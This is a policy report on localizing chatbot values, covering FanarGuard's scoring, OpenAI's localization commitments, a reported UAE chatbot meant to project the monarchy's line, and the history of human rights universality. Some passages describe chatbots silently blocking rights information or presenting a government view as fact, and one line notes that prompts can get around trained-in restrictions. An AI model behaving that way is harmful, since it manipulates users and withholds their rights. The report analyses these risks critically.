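# Regional AI Values and Universal Human Rights: Does Localization Fragment Shared Norms?

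## What regional AI values and universal norms are, and how they conflict

People in many countries now ask chatbots about marriage, religion, protest and crime, and most use systems built by a few companies. *Value localization* means changing what an AI system says or does on moral, political or social matters to suit a country, region or culture. Some governments want it because they expect imported systems to respect local law. Companies that sell abroad have commercial reasons for it, and critics of exported AI object to spreading one culture's assumptions to everyone else through software.

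Others worry about *universal norms*, standards that their defenders say apply everywhere. In this report, these are mainly human rights, truthfulness and non-discrimination. If every region gets a chatbot with its own values, a region could in effect opt out of norms that are supposed to bind everyone. One common proposal is to let regional versions differ as long as they all meet a *floor*, a shared set of minimum requirements. The dispute is then over what the floor should include and who has the standing to decide.

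### Where a chatbot's values come from

A language model acquires its values in stages. Developers first train it to predict text, from which it picks up attitudes as well as grammar and facts. People then write sample answers and rank competing ones, and the developers train the model towards what those people preferred. Some developers also write down principles. In Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues published in 2022, the model criticises and revises its own answers against an explicit list of principles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, calls human safety and human rights "paramount" to the company's mission. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that these techniques, which engineers commonly treat as technical procedure, contain "an unavoidable political philosophy", since somebody has to choose whose preferences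 count.

The choice of raters alone can change the result. *Building AI for the pluralistic society* (Davani and Prabhakaran, 2025) describes a Google project in which more than 4,000 people from 21 countries judged about 4,500 sentences for offensiveness. Raters in the Global South tended to be more sensitive to offence. Related research found that South Asian women were 53% less likely than White men to rate a conversation as safe. A developer who keeps only the majority rating for each item discards these differences before training begins.

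### The self-determination critique

The *self-determination critique* is the objection that a few foreign companies decide the values of AI used by peoples who had no say. The objection would still apply even if a company in California chose wisely for users in Nairobi or Lima, much as the objection to colonial rule applies even to a well-run colony.

The argument predates ChatGPT. *Decolonial AI* (2020) applied the idea of coloniality to algorithms. Coloniality refers to the values, institutions and systems of knowledge that survive from the colonial past and go unquestioned today. In Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022), the Stanford fellow Sabelo Mhlambi argued that better data, the usual technical remedy, will not solve the problem because the people with the skills and the capital still decide which problems AI is for and which systems get built. An essay from Chatham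 House, the London policy institute, extends the argument to regulators, because African states may comply with the EU's AI Act simply to reach European markets and so lose the chance to govern AI by their own communal values. The argument has since reached the general press. In Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* (2026), Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation and a fellow at Queen's University, says that chatbot answers increasingly shape how people understand their own culture and history, and even what they accept as true.

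Some warnings about countries becoming AI colonies concern data and dependence rather than values. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports a speech by Vivek Raghavan, who compared India's position to exporting cotton and importing cloth. Raghavan has a commercial interest in the issue, since he co-founded Sarvam, an Indian model developer. A country could end its dependence by building its own models and still find that they express foreign values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that Chinese models tended to reinforce American values even though Beijing has directed developers to align AI with "socialist core values". The paper suggests this is because of English-heavy training text and training methods designed in the United States, but that explanation is conjecture, and the result may not hold for other models. Still,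 the finding is evidence against assuming that a model built in a country will reflect that country's values.

Regional settings let an AI's values differ between countries instead of applying one set to everybody. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), for example, describes local relevance as a matter of local languages, local laws and "cultural norms and values". But the critique concerns who chooses the values, and a foreign company still makes that choice when it picks the settings for a country.

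If the country's government chooses the values instead, its preferences will be local but may not be shared by its people. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems and so retain self-determination over them. This definition doesn't specify who in the country exercises that capacity. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes companies that sell sovereignty as a service, and quotes a warning from Jiang and Belli that projects labeled "digital sovereignty" may often "disguise ambitions to intensify control".

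### The Universal Declaration and the two covenants

Three United Nations documents are the obvious candidates for a minimum set of universal norms. The General Assembly adopted the first, the *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (UDHR), in December 1948, in circumstances that critics and defenders still dispute. Its thirty articles cover rights ranging from life, liberty and freedom from torture to work, education and rest. The Assembly proclaimed it "a common standard of achievement for all peoples and all nations". It is a declaration rather than a treaty, so no state has ratified it.

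Two treaties then turned most of its contents into law. The Assembly adopted both on 16 December 1966, and both entered into force in 1976. Under the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), each state party must respect and ensure rights such as fair trial, free expression and freedom of religion for everyone within its territory and jurisdiction. It must also ensure its citizens' right to vote. The United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) covers work, health, education and social security. A state undertakes to realise these rights "progressively", to the maximum of its available resources, but its duty not to discriminate applies immediately. Both covenants bind only the states that join them, and most states have joined. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close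 to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 175 parties to the civil and political covenant and 173 to the economic, social and cultural one.

Both covenants open with the same sentence: "All peoples have the right of self-determination." Critics of exported AI can therefore base their case on human rights law, and some do. Chatham House discusses digital colonialism but still wants diversity in AI to rest on an internationally developed human rights framework. The right to self-determination belongs to peoples, however, and article 5 of each covenant rules out reading any provision as permission to destroy the other rights. Under the covenants, a government cannot invoke self-determination to abolish the equality of spouses. But the civil and political covenant does allow legal restrictions on expression where these are necessary to protect national security, public order, public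 health or morals, or other people's rights. Some differences between regional chatbots would fall well within what it allows.

Only states can join the covenants, so no AI company is a party to either. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) say that businesses should respect at least the rights in the UDHR and the covenants wherever they operate, in addition to obeying national law. But the Principles expressly create no new obligations in international law. States have a legal duty to protect people from abuse by businesses within their own territory and jurisdiction, but international law does not generally require them to regulate what their companies do abroad.

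This leaves a gap in protection. Suppose a company exports a chatbot to a country whose government does not want it to discuss women's rights. The duty to protect the users falls on that same government. The company also has a responsibility, but international law does not enforce it, and the company's home state has no general duty to step in.

### Three candidate floors

Human rights, truthfulness and non-discrimination are different kinds of requirements, though they are often listed together. A regional chatbot can meet one while failing another.

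Human rights are entitlements that people hold, primarily against states. They are set out in writing, with permitted limits, and people have argued for decades about how to apply both. They do not apply directly to software that generates text. A chatbot cannot jail anyone, but it can misinform a prisoner about the right to a lawyer or help an official draft an unlawful order. A minimum standard based on human rights has to specify which outputs of this kind count as breaches. Even Davani and Prabhakaran, who mostly want models to adapt, allow that universal human rights may sometimes be a desirable baseline.

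Truthfulness depends on whether a statement matches the facts, so it can apply everywhere without a treaty. Whether a country has ratified a covenant, for example, has the same answer in every region. But none of the three United Nations documents gives anyone a right to a true answer from a machine. The closest provision, article 19 of the UDHR, protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information" across frontiers. In practice, developers set the standards for truthfulness and can change them. Under OpenAI's principle "Seek the truth together", its models should avoid steering users with an agenda and should be objective by default.

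Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires the law to prohibit discrimination on grounds that include sex, religion, language and political opinion. Unlike most other rights, non-discrimination is comparative, so finding a breach requires comparing how different people are treated. For example, a chatbot that gives men thorough legal advice and women only two vague lines discriminates, even if both lines are accurate, whereas one that gives everyone the same poor advice does not.

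The difference matters most where a local law is discriminatory. A truthful chatbot has to report that law. A developer who tests for equality too crudely might block the report or train the model to describe the law as fairer than it is. Someone who relied on that answer would be worse off.

### Three senses of fragmentation

The claim that localization will "fragment" shared norms can mean any of three things, and an invented case helps to separate them. A married woman asks a chatbot whether she may take a job that her husband forbids. The chatbot has a different regional version for each of three countries, A, B and C. The law in A gives a husband no say, but in B and C he can ask a court to stop her. All three countries have joined both covenants, under which she has a right to work that she "freely chooses or accepts" and to equal rights within marriage.

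*Divergent answers* are the weakest sense. The version in A replies that she may, and that her husband's consent has no legal weight. The version in B replies that he could go to court, explains how she might contest the case, and adds that her country has accepted treaties that conflict with this law. The replies differ because the laws differ, but both could meet the same standard of being true and treating her as her husband's equal.

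Now suppose that the developers write B its own marking sheet, which requires support for the authority of husbands where A's requires support for the equality of spouses. The version in B tells the woman that a good wife gives way. That answer is correct under B's sheet but fails under A's, and there is no common sheet to settle the matter. A and B now have *divergent standards*. Calling B's standards "B's values" also takes a side, since the wife lives in B too and may not share them. *Justice After Identity* observes that alignment in general can produce a system that reflects the values of a majority and still imposes serious burdens on minorities.

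*Lost access*, the strongest sense, means that people can no longer learn of a shared norm, or invoke it, through the system they use. The woman in C then asks whether any international agreement supports her. The chatbot says there is none or changes the subject, or a filter removes its reply before she sees it. The covenants still bind her country, but she cannot find that out, so she cannot cite them to her husband, an employer or a judge.

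Divergent standards and lost access can occur separately. The version in B might promote obedience but still quote the covenants accurately on request, so she could use them in an argument. The version in C might have the same official standards as A but still deny her that information because a clumsy filter unintentionally blocks material on women's rights. Comparing first replies across regions would flag A and B even in the harmless version of the story, and could miss C if its first reply were bland enough. Detecting lost access requires asking the follow-up question, while detecting divergent standards requires seeing the rules the developer uses to grade each version.

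### Why a widely violated norm can still be universal

When defenders of human rights call a norm universal, they mean that it applies to everyone, including those who break it. The equality of spouses can be universal in this sense even though many husbands ignore it. The word can also mean that everyone follows a norm, or at least accepts it, but that is a different claim. According to *Worldwide influence of the International Bill of Human Rights*, the UDHR remains valid for every person "regardless of whether or not Governments have formally accepted its principles", and serves as a yardstick for compliance everywhere. Widespread violations do not invalidate that standard, and the preamble to the UDHR gives "barbarous acts" as a reason for having a declaration at all.

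Violations of a norm don't disprove its universality, but its defenders still have to show that it binds everyone. Open disagreement makes this harder than disobedience does, because a government that tortures in secret and denies it has conceded something to the norm, unlike one that defends torture on principle. Gardels, in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, argues that there is no universal agreement on one conception of the good life, or on the values and rights that flow from it. Supporters of universality can respond by pointing to ratifications. According to the United Nations, every member state has ratified at least one of the nine core human rights treaties, and 80 percent have ratified four or more. These figures are good evidence of what governments have agreed to on paper, but weaker evidence of what populations believe and no evidence of compliance.

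The distinction matters for value localization because developers who want a model to reflect a region's norms have to learn those norms from local text, local ratings and opinion surveys, which record what people there say and do. Where wives commonly give up jobs on their husbands' orders, these sources may well show the practice as custom. If developers then fit a model to these sources with no other check, the model will present the violation of a right as a local value.

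## How a model is given regional values

A developer who has gathered a region's norms can build them into a model at five points. The developer can choose the text the model first learns from, train it further on selected examples, write instructions that apply to every conversation, screen its answers with a second model, or block particular content because a law requires it. Earlier changes tend to affect more of what the model says and are harder to reverse.

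### Training data and fine-tuning

A developer could add a country's newspapers, legal codes and religious commentary to the training text, or reduce the share of English. This would change what the model treats as normal on every subject at once. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025), a paper from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, argues that today's mostly English training text gives models Western assumptions, which later training has to suppress. Users cannot see changes to the training text, and the only sure way to undo their effects is to retrain the model.

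Few governments can use this method on the strongest models, because few countries can build them. It is cheaper to take a finished model and resume its first stage of training, using local text. The Qatari institute did this with one of Google's small Gemma models to make a version of Fanar, its Arabic chatbot.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on selected examples to change its behaviour. To teach values, developers usually use sample answers and rankings like those described earlier. The model then answers similar questions differently, including many that the examples did not cover. Fatehkia and colleagues think that facts about a culture are fairly easy to teach but that values need richer and more consistent examples. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) reports that OpenAI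 relies on fine-tuning for local markets because retraining a whole model would cost too much.

In the Qatari paper, three raters judged how well answers from five models fitted Arab norms. They gave failing scores to about 20% of the answers from two models built for Arabic speakers, Fanar and the Saudi model ALLaM, and to 30–37% of those from three general-purpose models. Regional training therefore reduced the mismatch, but the comparison can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of training text, since the regional models differ from the others in both.

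Users cannot tell from an answer whether an attitude came from the original training text or from a ministry's request. Anyone who kept a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning can easily undo the changes. Users don't have that copy, but they can sometimes get around trained-in restrictions with a cleverly worded prompt.

### Standing instructions

Operators can also steer a model with text placed before every conversation, which users normally do not see. The text takes almost no effort to write, and deleting it immediately restores the model's earlier behaviour.

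Giving a model regional values doesn't take much text. To produce training examples, Fatehkia and colleagues had several models answer questions under one of two instructions, each about a paragraph long. One called for respect for the values and traditions of Arab and Middle Eastern societies, and the other for answers that reflect "contemporary Western liberal democratic values". Both also barred the models from explicitly mentioning which culture they were representing. That made sense for training data, but a public chatbot with the same instruction would present a regional viewpoint without telling users it was regional.

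Companies can limit what such instructions may change. OpenAI's October *Model Spec* (2025) gives fixed rules the most authority, followed by OpenAI's own messages to the model, instructions from developers (customers who build services on its models), and requests from users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity, which are not among the fixed rules, as defaults that explicit instructions can override. It adds that developers and users may steer even a model's "point-of-view" within safety limits.

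OpenAI reasons that an explicit instruction keeps the change transparent. It is transparent to whoever wrote the instruction, but when that is a developer, users may not know the instruction exists, as OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec*. A ministry that built a chatbot on OpenAI's models could therefore instruct it to take the government's side, and citizens would see the chatbot's answers but not the instruction.

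### FanarGuard, a filter with two scores

A *moderation filter* is a separate model that scores prompts or answers so that an operator can block some of them without changing the main model. The operator decides what the user sees, such as a refusal, a blander answer or an explanation of the block.

FanarGuard, which the Qatari institute released in November 2025, is an unusually well-documented example. It gives each Arabic or English answer one score from 1 to 5 for harmlessness and another for cultural alignment. Fatehkia and colleagues began with answers that Fanar's users had flagged as out of line with Arab norms. They sorted these into topics and added more topics. The final list includes halal food, cosmetic surgery, male guardianship laws, apostasy, and the equality of men and women.

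Language models then wrote about 22,000 questions on these topics, and other models answered them under the two opposing instructions. The researchers added material from public safety datasets and had a panel of large language models judge the answers. They averaged the judges' scores for harmlessness but used the lowest score for cultural alignment, so one strict judge could mark an answer as misaligned. After balancing the data, they had about 468,000 pairs of prompts and answers with a harmlessness score and 434,000 with a cultural alignment score. They trained FanarGuard, a small model, to predict both scores.

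An operator can easily adjust a filter at any time by changing the threshold set for each score. Changing what the scores measure requires retraining, but this takes little compute. The largest version of FanarGuard took 71 hours to train on a single graphics processor. A university or a small ministry could train a similar filter, though neither could train a leading chatbot.

To check the cultural score, the researchers had three people rate 1,448 answers. The best version of FanarGuard differed from the raters' average by 0.79 points, while each rater differed from the average of the other two by 0.80. The researchers conclude that the filter agrees with people more closely than people agree with each other. This comparison slightly favors the filter, because the average of three ratings is a steadier target than the average of two. On a different measure, of rating consistency, the people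 scored 0.64 and the filter 0.54. Still, the filter did better than large models that had only the written scoring guide, which differed from the raters' average by 0.91 points.

Those figures measure agreement with three people, all with doctorates in the social sciences, two of whom lived in Egypt and one in Sudan. The researchers say they wanted to capture sharp contrasts between Arab and Western views and did not try to model differences within Arab societies. This filter would count a Tunisian feminist's disagreement with the majority view of marriage as an error.

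### What counts as misaligned

In the paper's opening example, a user asks whether it is OK to eat frog meat, and a model replies that it is generally safe and a delicacy. That answer conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies. A chatbot that took those norms into account would answer differently, and few universalists would object.

But the same cultural score also covers matters governed by the human rights covenants. In an appendix, Fatehkia and colleagues print the instruction they used to produce "unaligned" answers. Its list of Western principles includes "freedom of expression, gender equality, and social inclusion". The covenants, which most states have joined, guarantee both free expression and the equality of men and women. Yet the instruction presents these principles as the outlook of one civilisation, in contrast to that of another.

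The researchers had judge models score each answer produced this way separately instead of labeling them all as bad, so some may have scored well. But the judges' scoring guide also favors deference to regional norms. It lists gender roles among the cultural norms to respect, and it excludes accuracy from the score. An answer that "balances conflicting values without clear deference to regional norms" earns only a 3.

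In the earlier example of the woman whose husband forbids her to take a job, a chatbot might explain both the local custom and her right to equality in marriage, and leave her to decide. That answer fits the description of a 3, so an operator with a cultural threshold of 3.5 would block it. Here the filter applies a divergent standard, since the same answer would score well on a different marking sheet. If the operator didn't explain the block, she could also lose access to the norm.

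### Why the harmlessness score is not independent

Separate scores for harmlessness and cultural alignment might solve the problem of regional values. All countries could share the same minimum harmlessness score, while each chose its own threshold for cultural alignment. A country that wanted no cultural screening could turn the second score off.

FanarGuard's scores cannot do this, because both include the local standard. Under the harmlessness scoring guide in the appendix, judges apply standard safety criteria and "additionally take into account alignment with Arab culture and Islamic values". An answer that is "highly offensive or disrespectful" to those values fits the description of a score of 1, as does hate speech or incitement to violence. An answer must fully respect those values to get the top score.

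Suppose an operator in Brazil adopts the filter but turns off the cultural score, wanting only the harmlessness one. A user asks about blasphemy laws, and the chatbot criticises them in terms that the judges would have found somewhat offensive to Islamic values, which is one of the descriptions of a harmlessness score of 2. The filter learned from scores assigned on this basis, so it may rate the answer below a threshold of 3 and block it. Adjusting the two thresholds would not remove the cultural part from the harmlessness score, because the judges had already included it in the scores used to train the filter. Separating them would require new scores and another round of training.

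The overlap would also mislead anyone who used the score to compare countries. A low harmlessness score might mean that an answer helps someone build a weapon or that it lacks reverence. If another region built a filter that also counted its own cultural norms as part of harmlessness, equal scores from the two filters would not mean equal protection.

The practical effect of this is less clear. On five public safety tests in English, FanarGuard's harmlessness score was 0.84, close to the 0.86 of the best filter compared, on a measure that combines missed harms and false alarms. So it recognises ordinary dangers about as well as filters without the cultural clause. But these tests mostly cover things like violence, hate speech and attempts to trick a model into helping with a crime. They are a poor guide to answers that offend local values but harm nobody, which is where the two standards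 would differ.

A defender of FanarGuard could argue that no harmlessness score is free of culture, but that wouldn't justify including the same local values in both the shared score and the local one. Most filters rely on English-language data and on harm categories their makers chose, and the Google project described earlier found that people in different regions disagree about what is offensive. The argument is a fair criticism of filters that present themselves as neutral, and the Qatari researchers deserve credit for publishing their scoring guide. But a developer who doubts that offence can be judged universally has a good reason to count it only in the local score.

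### Blocking required by law

Developers block some content because a law prohibits it. They turn the legal rule into a list of topics or a test for prohibited content, and withhold whatever matches. If the law changes, they can remove the block without modifying the model.

A user who reads that the chatbot has left something out because of a local law knows there is something to look for, and may find it in a library, from a lawyer or in another chatbot. Without that notice, it looks as if the chatbot lacks the information or there is nothing to find. Silent blocking can therefore cause users to lose access to information even when little material is blocked.

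A chatbot can tell users when it blocks a request and still block too much. Albergotti imagines a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asks about gay rights gets a message that the request is illegal. Asking about gay rights is not the same as promoting LGBTQ+ content, so the chatbot in this example would restrict more than the law does. A visible message at least gives people a chance to point out the error.

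A system can notify users when a filter or legal block affects an answer, because each acts at a particular moment. Fine-tuning is harder to report because it makes some answers less likely before anyone asks a question. A model that has learned to avoid criticising a ruler may never draft the criticism, so there is no removal to report. The developer could still publish a general description of the training but could not reliably mark each affected answer.

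### OpenAI's promises and the products they cover

In its localization policy, published on 6 February 2026, OpenAI says that governments want "sovereign AI" that they can build with the company, and that its *Model Spec* limits what local versions may change. The two sets of commitments do not cover the same products.

The red lines apply to every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments. OpenAI will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for targeted or large-scale exclusion, for manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life, and it promises to protect users' privacy. These limits are serious, but they do not mention free expression or equality by name, and the policy does not appoint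 an outside body to decide when someone has crossed a line.

For products that it offers directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT, OpenAI promises more:

- People will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.
- Localization will not override the binding rules of the *Model Spec*. It may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts, a rule that is harder to apply where the facts themselves are in dispute.
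- When the law requires an omission, each affected answer will state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. OpenAI will also identify anything it adds.

The *Model Spec* of October 2025, published about three months before the policy, bars localization from overriding the higher rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". The policy's second promise omits this exception. Under the exception, a local law can change even the consumer product, and the user's protection is then the promise of notice. The policy does not address what OpenAI would do if a government also prohibited the notice.

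In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI encourages developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to keep the extra promises too, but does not require it. OpenAI justifies this by saying that users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. That option helps only people who know that the version they are using is different and who can use the consumer products instead.

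OpenAI has since replaced that text with a version organised around five core values, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. That judgement covers the document as a whole, so the wording of individual commitments may still have changed.

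### Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

The policy names one pilot, a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. Estonia's education ministry leads the project through the AI Leap Foundation. According to OpenAI, the programme reached more than 30,000 students, teachers and researchers in its first year. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that Estonian scientists worked with OpenAI's scientists on the product and built in the country's emphasis on self-directed learning, so that pupils would use the chatbot to learn rather than to avoid learning. Estonian officials present the project as a way to keep control. In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, a member of the AI Leap team argues that if Estonians do not steer the use of AI in schools themselves, the market and private companies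 will.

On the day OpenAI published the policy, Semafor ran Albergotti's report that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT fine-tuned for the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI officials told Albergotti that it was intended for the country's government. It was expected to speak the local Arabic dialect fluently and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

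That last claim rests on a single unnamed source and describes a hope while the details were still under discussion, so it does not show that OpenAI agreed. The ties between the parties are still a reason to take it seriously. G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, and an investment company backed by G42 had bought shares in OpenAI a few months earlier.

OpenAI's red lines would apply to such a chatbot because they cover all deployments and, as OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* states, the UAE was the first partner in OpenAI for Countries. It is less clear whether they forbid a chatbot from taking a political line. A chatbot that helps civil servants explain official policy does not obviously manipulate anyone. One that gave citizens the monarchy's view as fact would come much closer to breaking the ban on manipulation, and OpenAI would have to judge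 which uses the ban covers.

OpenAI's extra promises to keep the balance of facts and disclose omissions would probably not apply to a version it builds with G42 for a government's own use. As published, they cover only products offered directly to consumers. OpenAI could still write such terms into a contract, and the promises would take effect if it later offered the same version to the public as its own product. OpenAI planned to keep the global ChatGPT available in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law restricts content.

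Estonia's version has the same gap, because OpenAI describes ChatGPT Edu as a product for institutions, and it only encourages the administrators of such subscriptions to follow the extra promises. Estonian students are in little danger from a chatbot that nudges them to do their own homework, but their protection comes mainly from their ministry's aims and the country's laws and press. A government with other aims could sign up on the same written terms.

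OpenAI and G42 do not appear to have announced the release of the tuned ChatGPT since then, but their business together has grown. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI signed four agreements with organisations in Abu Dhabi, covering government, energy and investment. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, which carries the state news agency's account, also reports a five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary, Inception42, to spread OpenAI's models through government, business and education. It does not mention a chatbot with a political outlook. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that a senior Abu Dhabi official dated the government partnership to early 2026. Semafor's report appeared at about that time, but this does not show that the two projects are connected.

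The government agreement localizes a system in another way. Abu Dhabi is converting some of its regulations into a form that AI can process, so that the system can help officials check permit and certificate applications. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that a pilot is already running on food imports, that officials make the final decisions, and that each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it. An importer's lawyer could in principle ask for that rule and argue that the system had misapplied it. This would not be possible with a model fine-tuned to share a government's political outlook, because there would be no specific rule behind its assessment.

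## The charge that universal rights are a Western export

The Qatari researchers listed freedom of expression and gender equality as Western principles in their instruction for producing culturally "unaligned" answers, but they did not defend the label. Many governments and scholars describe human rights in general as Western. If they are right, a floor built from human rights would be one region's values presented as universal.

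The charge combines four claims. The first is that the rights came from the West, the second is that their content favors Western ways of life, and the third is that powerful Western states enforce them selectively. The fourth and newest is that AI companies now spread these values to people who never agreed to them. Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, a right first written down in Paris might suit everyone. Even if every culture had discovered a right for itself, a state could still use it as a pretext for an invasion.

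### The anthropologists' warning of 1947

In June 1947, the American Anthropological Association sent its *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) to the UN commission preparing the UDHR, asking how a declaration could apply to all human beings without merely stating the values of Western Europe and America. The statement argues that people develop their personalities only through the culture of their society, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultures. It adds that no one has discovered a scientific technique for ranking cultures by quality. Finally, it argues that standards are "relative to the culture from which they derive", so a declaration that grows out of one culture's morals will to that extent fail to apply to mankind as a whole.

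European empires still ruled much of Asia and Africa at the time. The statement describes how talk of the "white man's burden" had helped those empires exploit millions of people and deny them control of their own affairs.

The last step of the argument fails because where a value came from does not determine how widely it applies. The statement itself contains a counterexample, describing the slogan "Liberty, Equality, Fraternity" as never more revolutionary than when people fought to extend it to France's slave-owning colonies. Those people took an idea from the society that had enslaved them and applied it more consistently than its originators had. In a 1998 essay carried by Rediff, the economist Amartya Sen observed that leaders of independence movements such as Gandhi and Sun Yat-sen had readily praised the West for developing ideas about rights. Sen thought the important question was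 whether Western and other traditions really divide over these ideas, not where the ideas had most recently come from.

The origin of a right still matters somewhat, because people who draft rules tend to take their own circumstances for granted. Decimal numerals came from India, and anyone can test them by doing a sum. Rights have no comparable test, so it matters more who helped write them and who has accepted them since.

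The anthropologists later changed their position. According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020), Melville Herskovits wrote the 1947 text in a personal capacity, although the association's journal presented it as the executive board's. By the 1990s anthropologists were combining research with activism for vulnerable indigenous groups, and some pressed for a new statement. The association's members then adopted the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999), which takes the UDHR as its baseline. It recognises a right to produce and change one's culture, so long as this does not diminish others' capacity to do the same.

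The 2020 text still reflects some of the old suspicion. It calls earlier attempts to write down human rights "culture-bound" and opposes any jurisdiction imposing its interpretation on another, but it also describes the rights as inherent in human existence. A vote among anthropologists cannot show that the 1947 argument was wrong. Still, it is striking that work with marginalised peoples moved the profession towards human rights.

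### Who wrote the Universal Declaration

Makau Mutua makes the historical claim bluntly in *Savages, Victims, and Saviors* (2001). He argues that the West could impose its philosophy of human rights on the rest of the world because it dominated the UN at its founding.

The great powers were not eager to promote human rights at first, and their draft of the UN Charter mentioned them only once. Glendon (2020) describes how the twenty Latin American delegations, the largest bloc at the founding conference, were in a position to press for more. An inter-American conference had already adopted a declaration in defence of human rights in 1938. Sikkink (2015), in *Latin America's Protagonist Role in Human Rights*, argues that most accounts overlook this contribution and trace international human rights to the Global North.

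Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the drafting, with Charles Malik of Lebanon and Peng Chun Chang of China as the other officers. In memoirs that the United Nations quotes, Roosevelt recalled Chang saying that the declaration should reflect more than Western ideas. Malik replied by explaining the philosophy of Thomas Aquinas, and Chang suggested that the UN's staff spend a few months studying Confucianism. Both men held American doctorates, as a critic could fairly point out, but they argued from different philosophies. Delegates who disagreed about why people have rights could still agree on a list of them.

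Delegates from smaller and poorer states also changed the text. openDemocracy's *How human rights went global*, a history by the political scientist Susan Waltz, traces many provisions to the people who fought for them:

- Delegates from India, the Dominican Republic and Denmark got "all men" changed to "all human beings". Malay Mail (2023) reports that Hansa Mehta of India usually receives the credit for this change to article 1.
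- When someone suggested making allowances for cultural practices in the ban on torture, the Philippine delegate argued successfully against it.
- Pakistan's delegate insisted on "full age" as the condition for marriage, in a debate with Saudi Arabia's. The alternative, "legal marriageable age", would have let a state permit child marriage by setting the age low.
- Egypt's delegate supplied the wording that extends the rights to peoples in territories under the member states' jurisdiction, which included their colonies.

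The examples of Mehta and the Pakistani delegate count against the claim that gender equality is a Western import. According to openDemocracy, delegates from the other states also scrutinised the draft and voted on it article by article, rather than merely signing a finished Western text.

A committee of the General Assembly discussed 168 amendments over 81 meetings, according to the UN Library Geneva. On 10 December 1948, 48 of the 58 member states voted for the declaration, none voted against it, eight abstained, and Yemen and Honduras were absent. The abstainers were six communist states, Saudi Arabia, and South Africa, which had just begun to build apartheid.

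Those figures overstate the agreement, because much of Asia and Africa was under colonial rule and had no seat. Some governments that voted for universal rights were ruling millions of people who had no say in the decision. This exclusion is the best evidence for the historical claim.

Later events fit the claim less well. In an essay for Rorotoko, the historian Roland Burke describes a debate in October 1950 over the new human rights treaty. The countries that wanted to keep their colonies cited cultural difference as a reason to weaken the treaty's universality. Delegates from Iraq, Egypt and India opposed them and won. In 1966 a much larger General Assembly, with many former colonies among its members, adopted both covenants unanimously. Burke adds that by then a wave of dictatorships in the same countries was turning against universality.

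Mutua warns against reading much into such votes, because most Third World governments may not have represented their peoples. That doubt is reasonable, and it applies equally when the same governments reject a right in the name of their people's culture.

### The Bangkok Declaration and "Asian values"

In the spring of 1993, representatives of Asian states met in Bangkok to prepare for a world conference on human rights. In the resulting *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (HURIGHTS OSAKA, 1993), the governments reaffirmed their commitment to the UDHR and agreed that "no violation of human rights can be justified", though people often cite the declaration as a rejection of universal rights. In paragraph 8, the disputed passage, they called human rights universal in nature but asked states to consider them while "bearing in mind the significance of national and regional particularities"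 and differences of history, culture and religion.

Paragraph 8's call to bear particularities in mind could cover both a court that adapts fair-trial procedure to local institutions and a government that claims its traditions excuse it from holding fair trials at all. Other paragraphs stress sovereignty, non-interference and an end to human rights conditions on aid. Walsh calls the declaration more a manifesto about states' rights than human rights, full of "escape clauses".

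Many Asian activists agreed. Green Left's *Human rights* reports that non-governmental organisations told their governments, before the declaration came out, that international solidarity did not encroach on sovereignty. HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Our Common Humanity Asian Human Rights Charter* (1998) reproduces a later charter that dismisses theories of "Asian Values" as "a thin disguise" for authoritarianism. The governments' complaint that international bodies dealt mainly with one category of rights was stronger, but it supports taking economic and social rights more seriously, and the UDHR already includes them.

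Some officials went further than the declaration. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, contrasted Asian and Western ideas of society and defended authoritarian government as good for economic growth. Sen (1997) answered both points in *Human Rights and Asian Values*. Sen found that systematic studies gave no real support to the idea that political rights slow economic growth.

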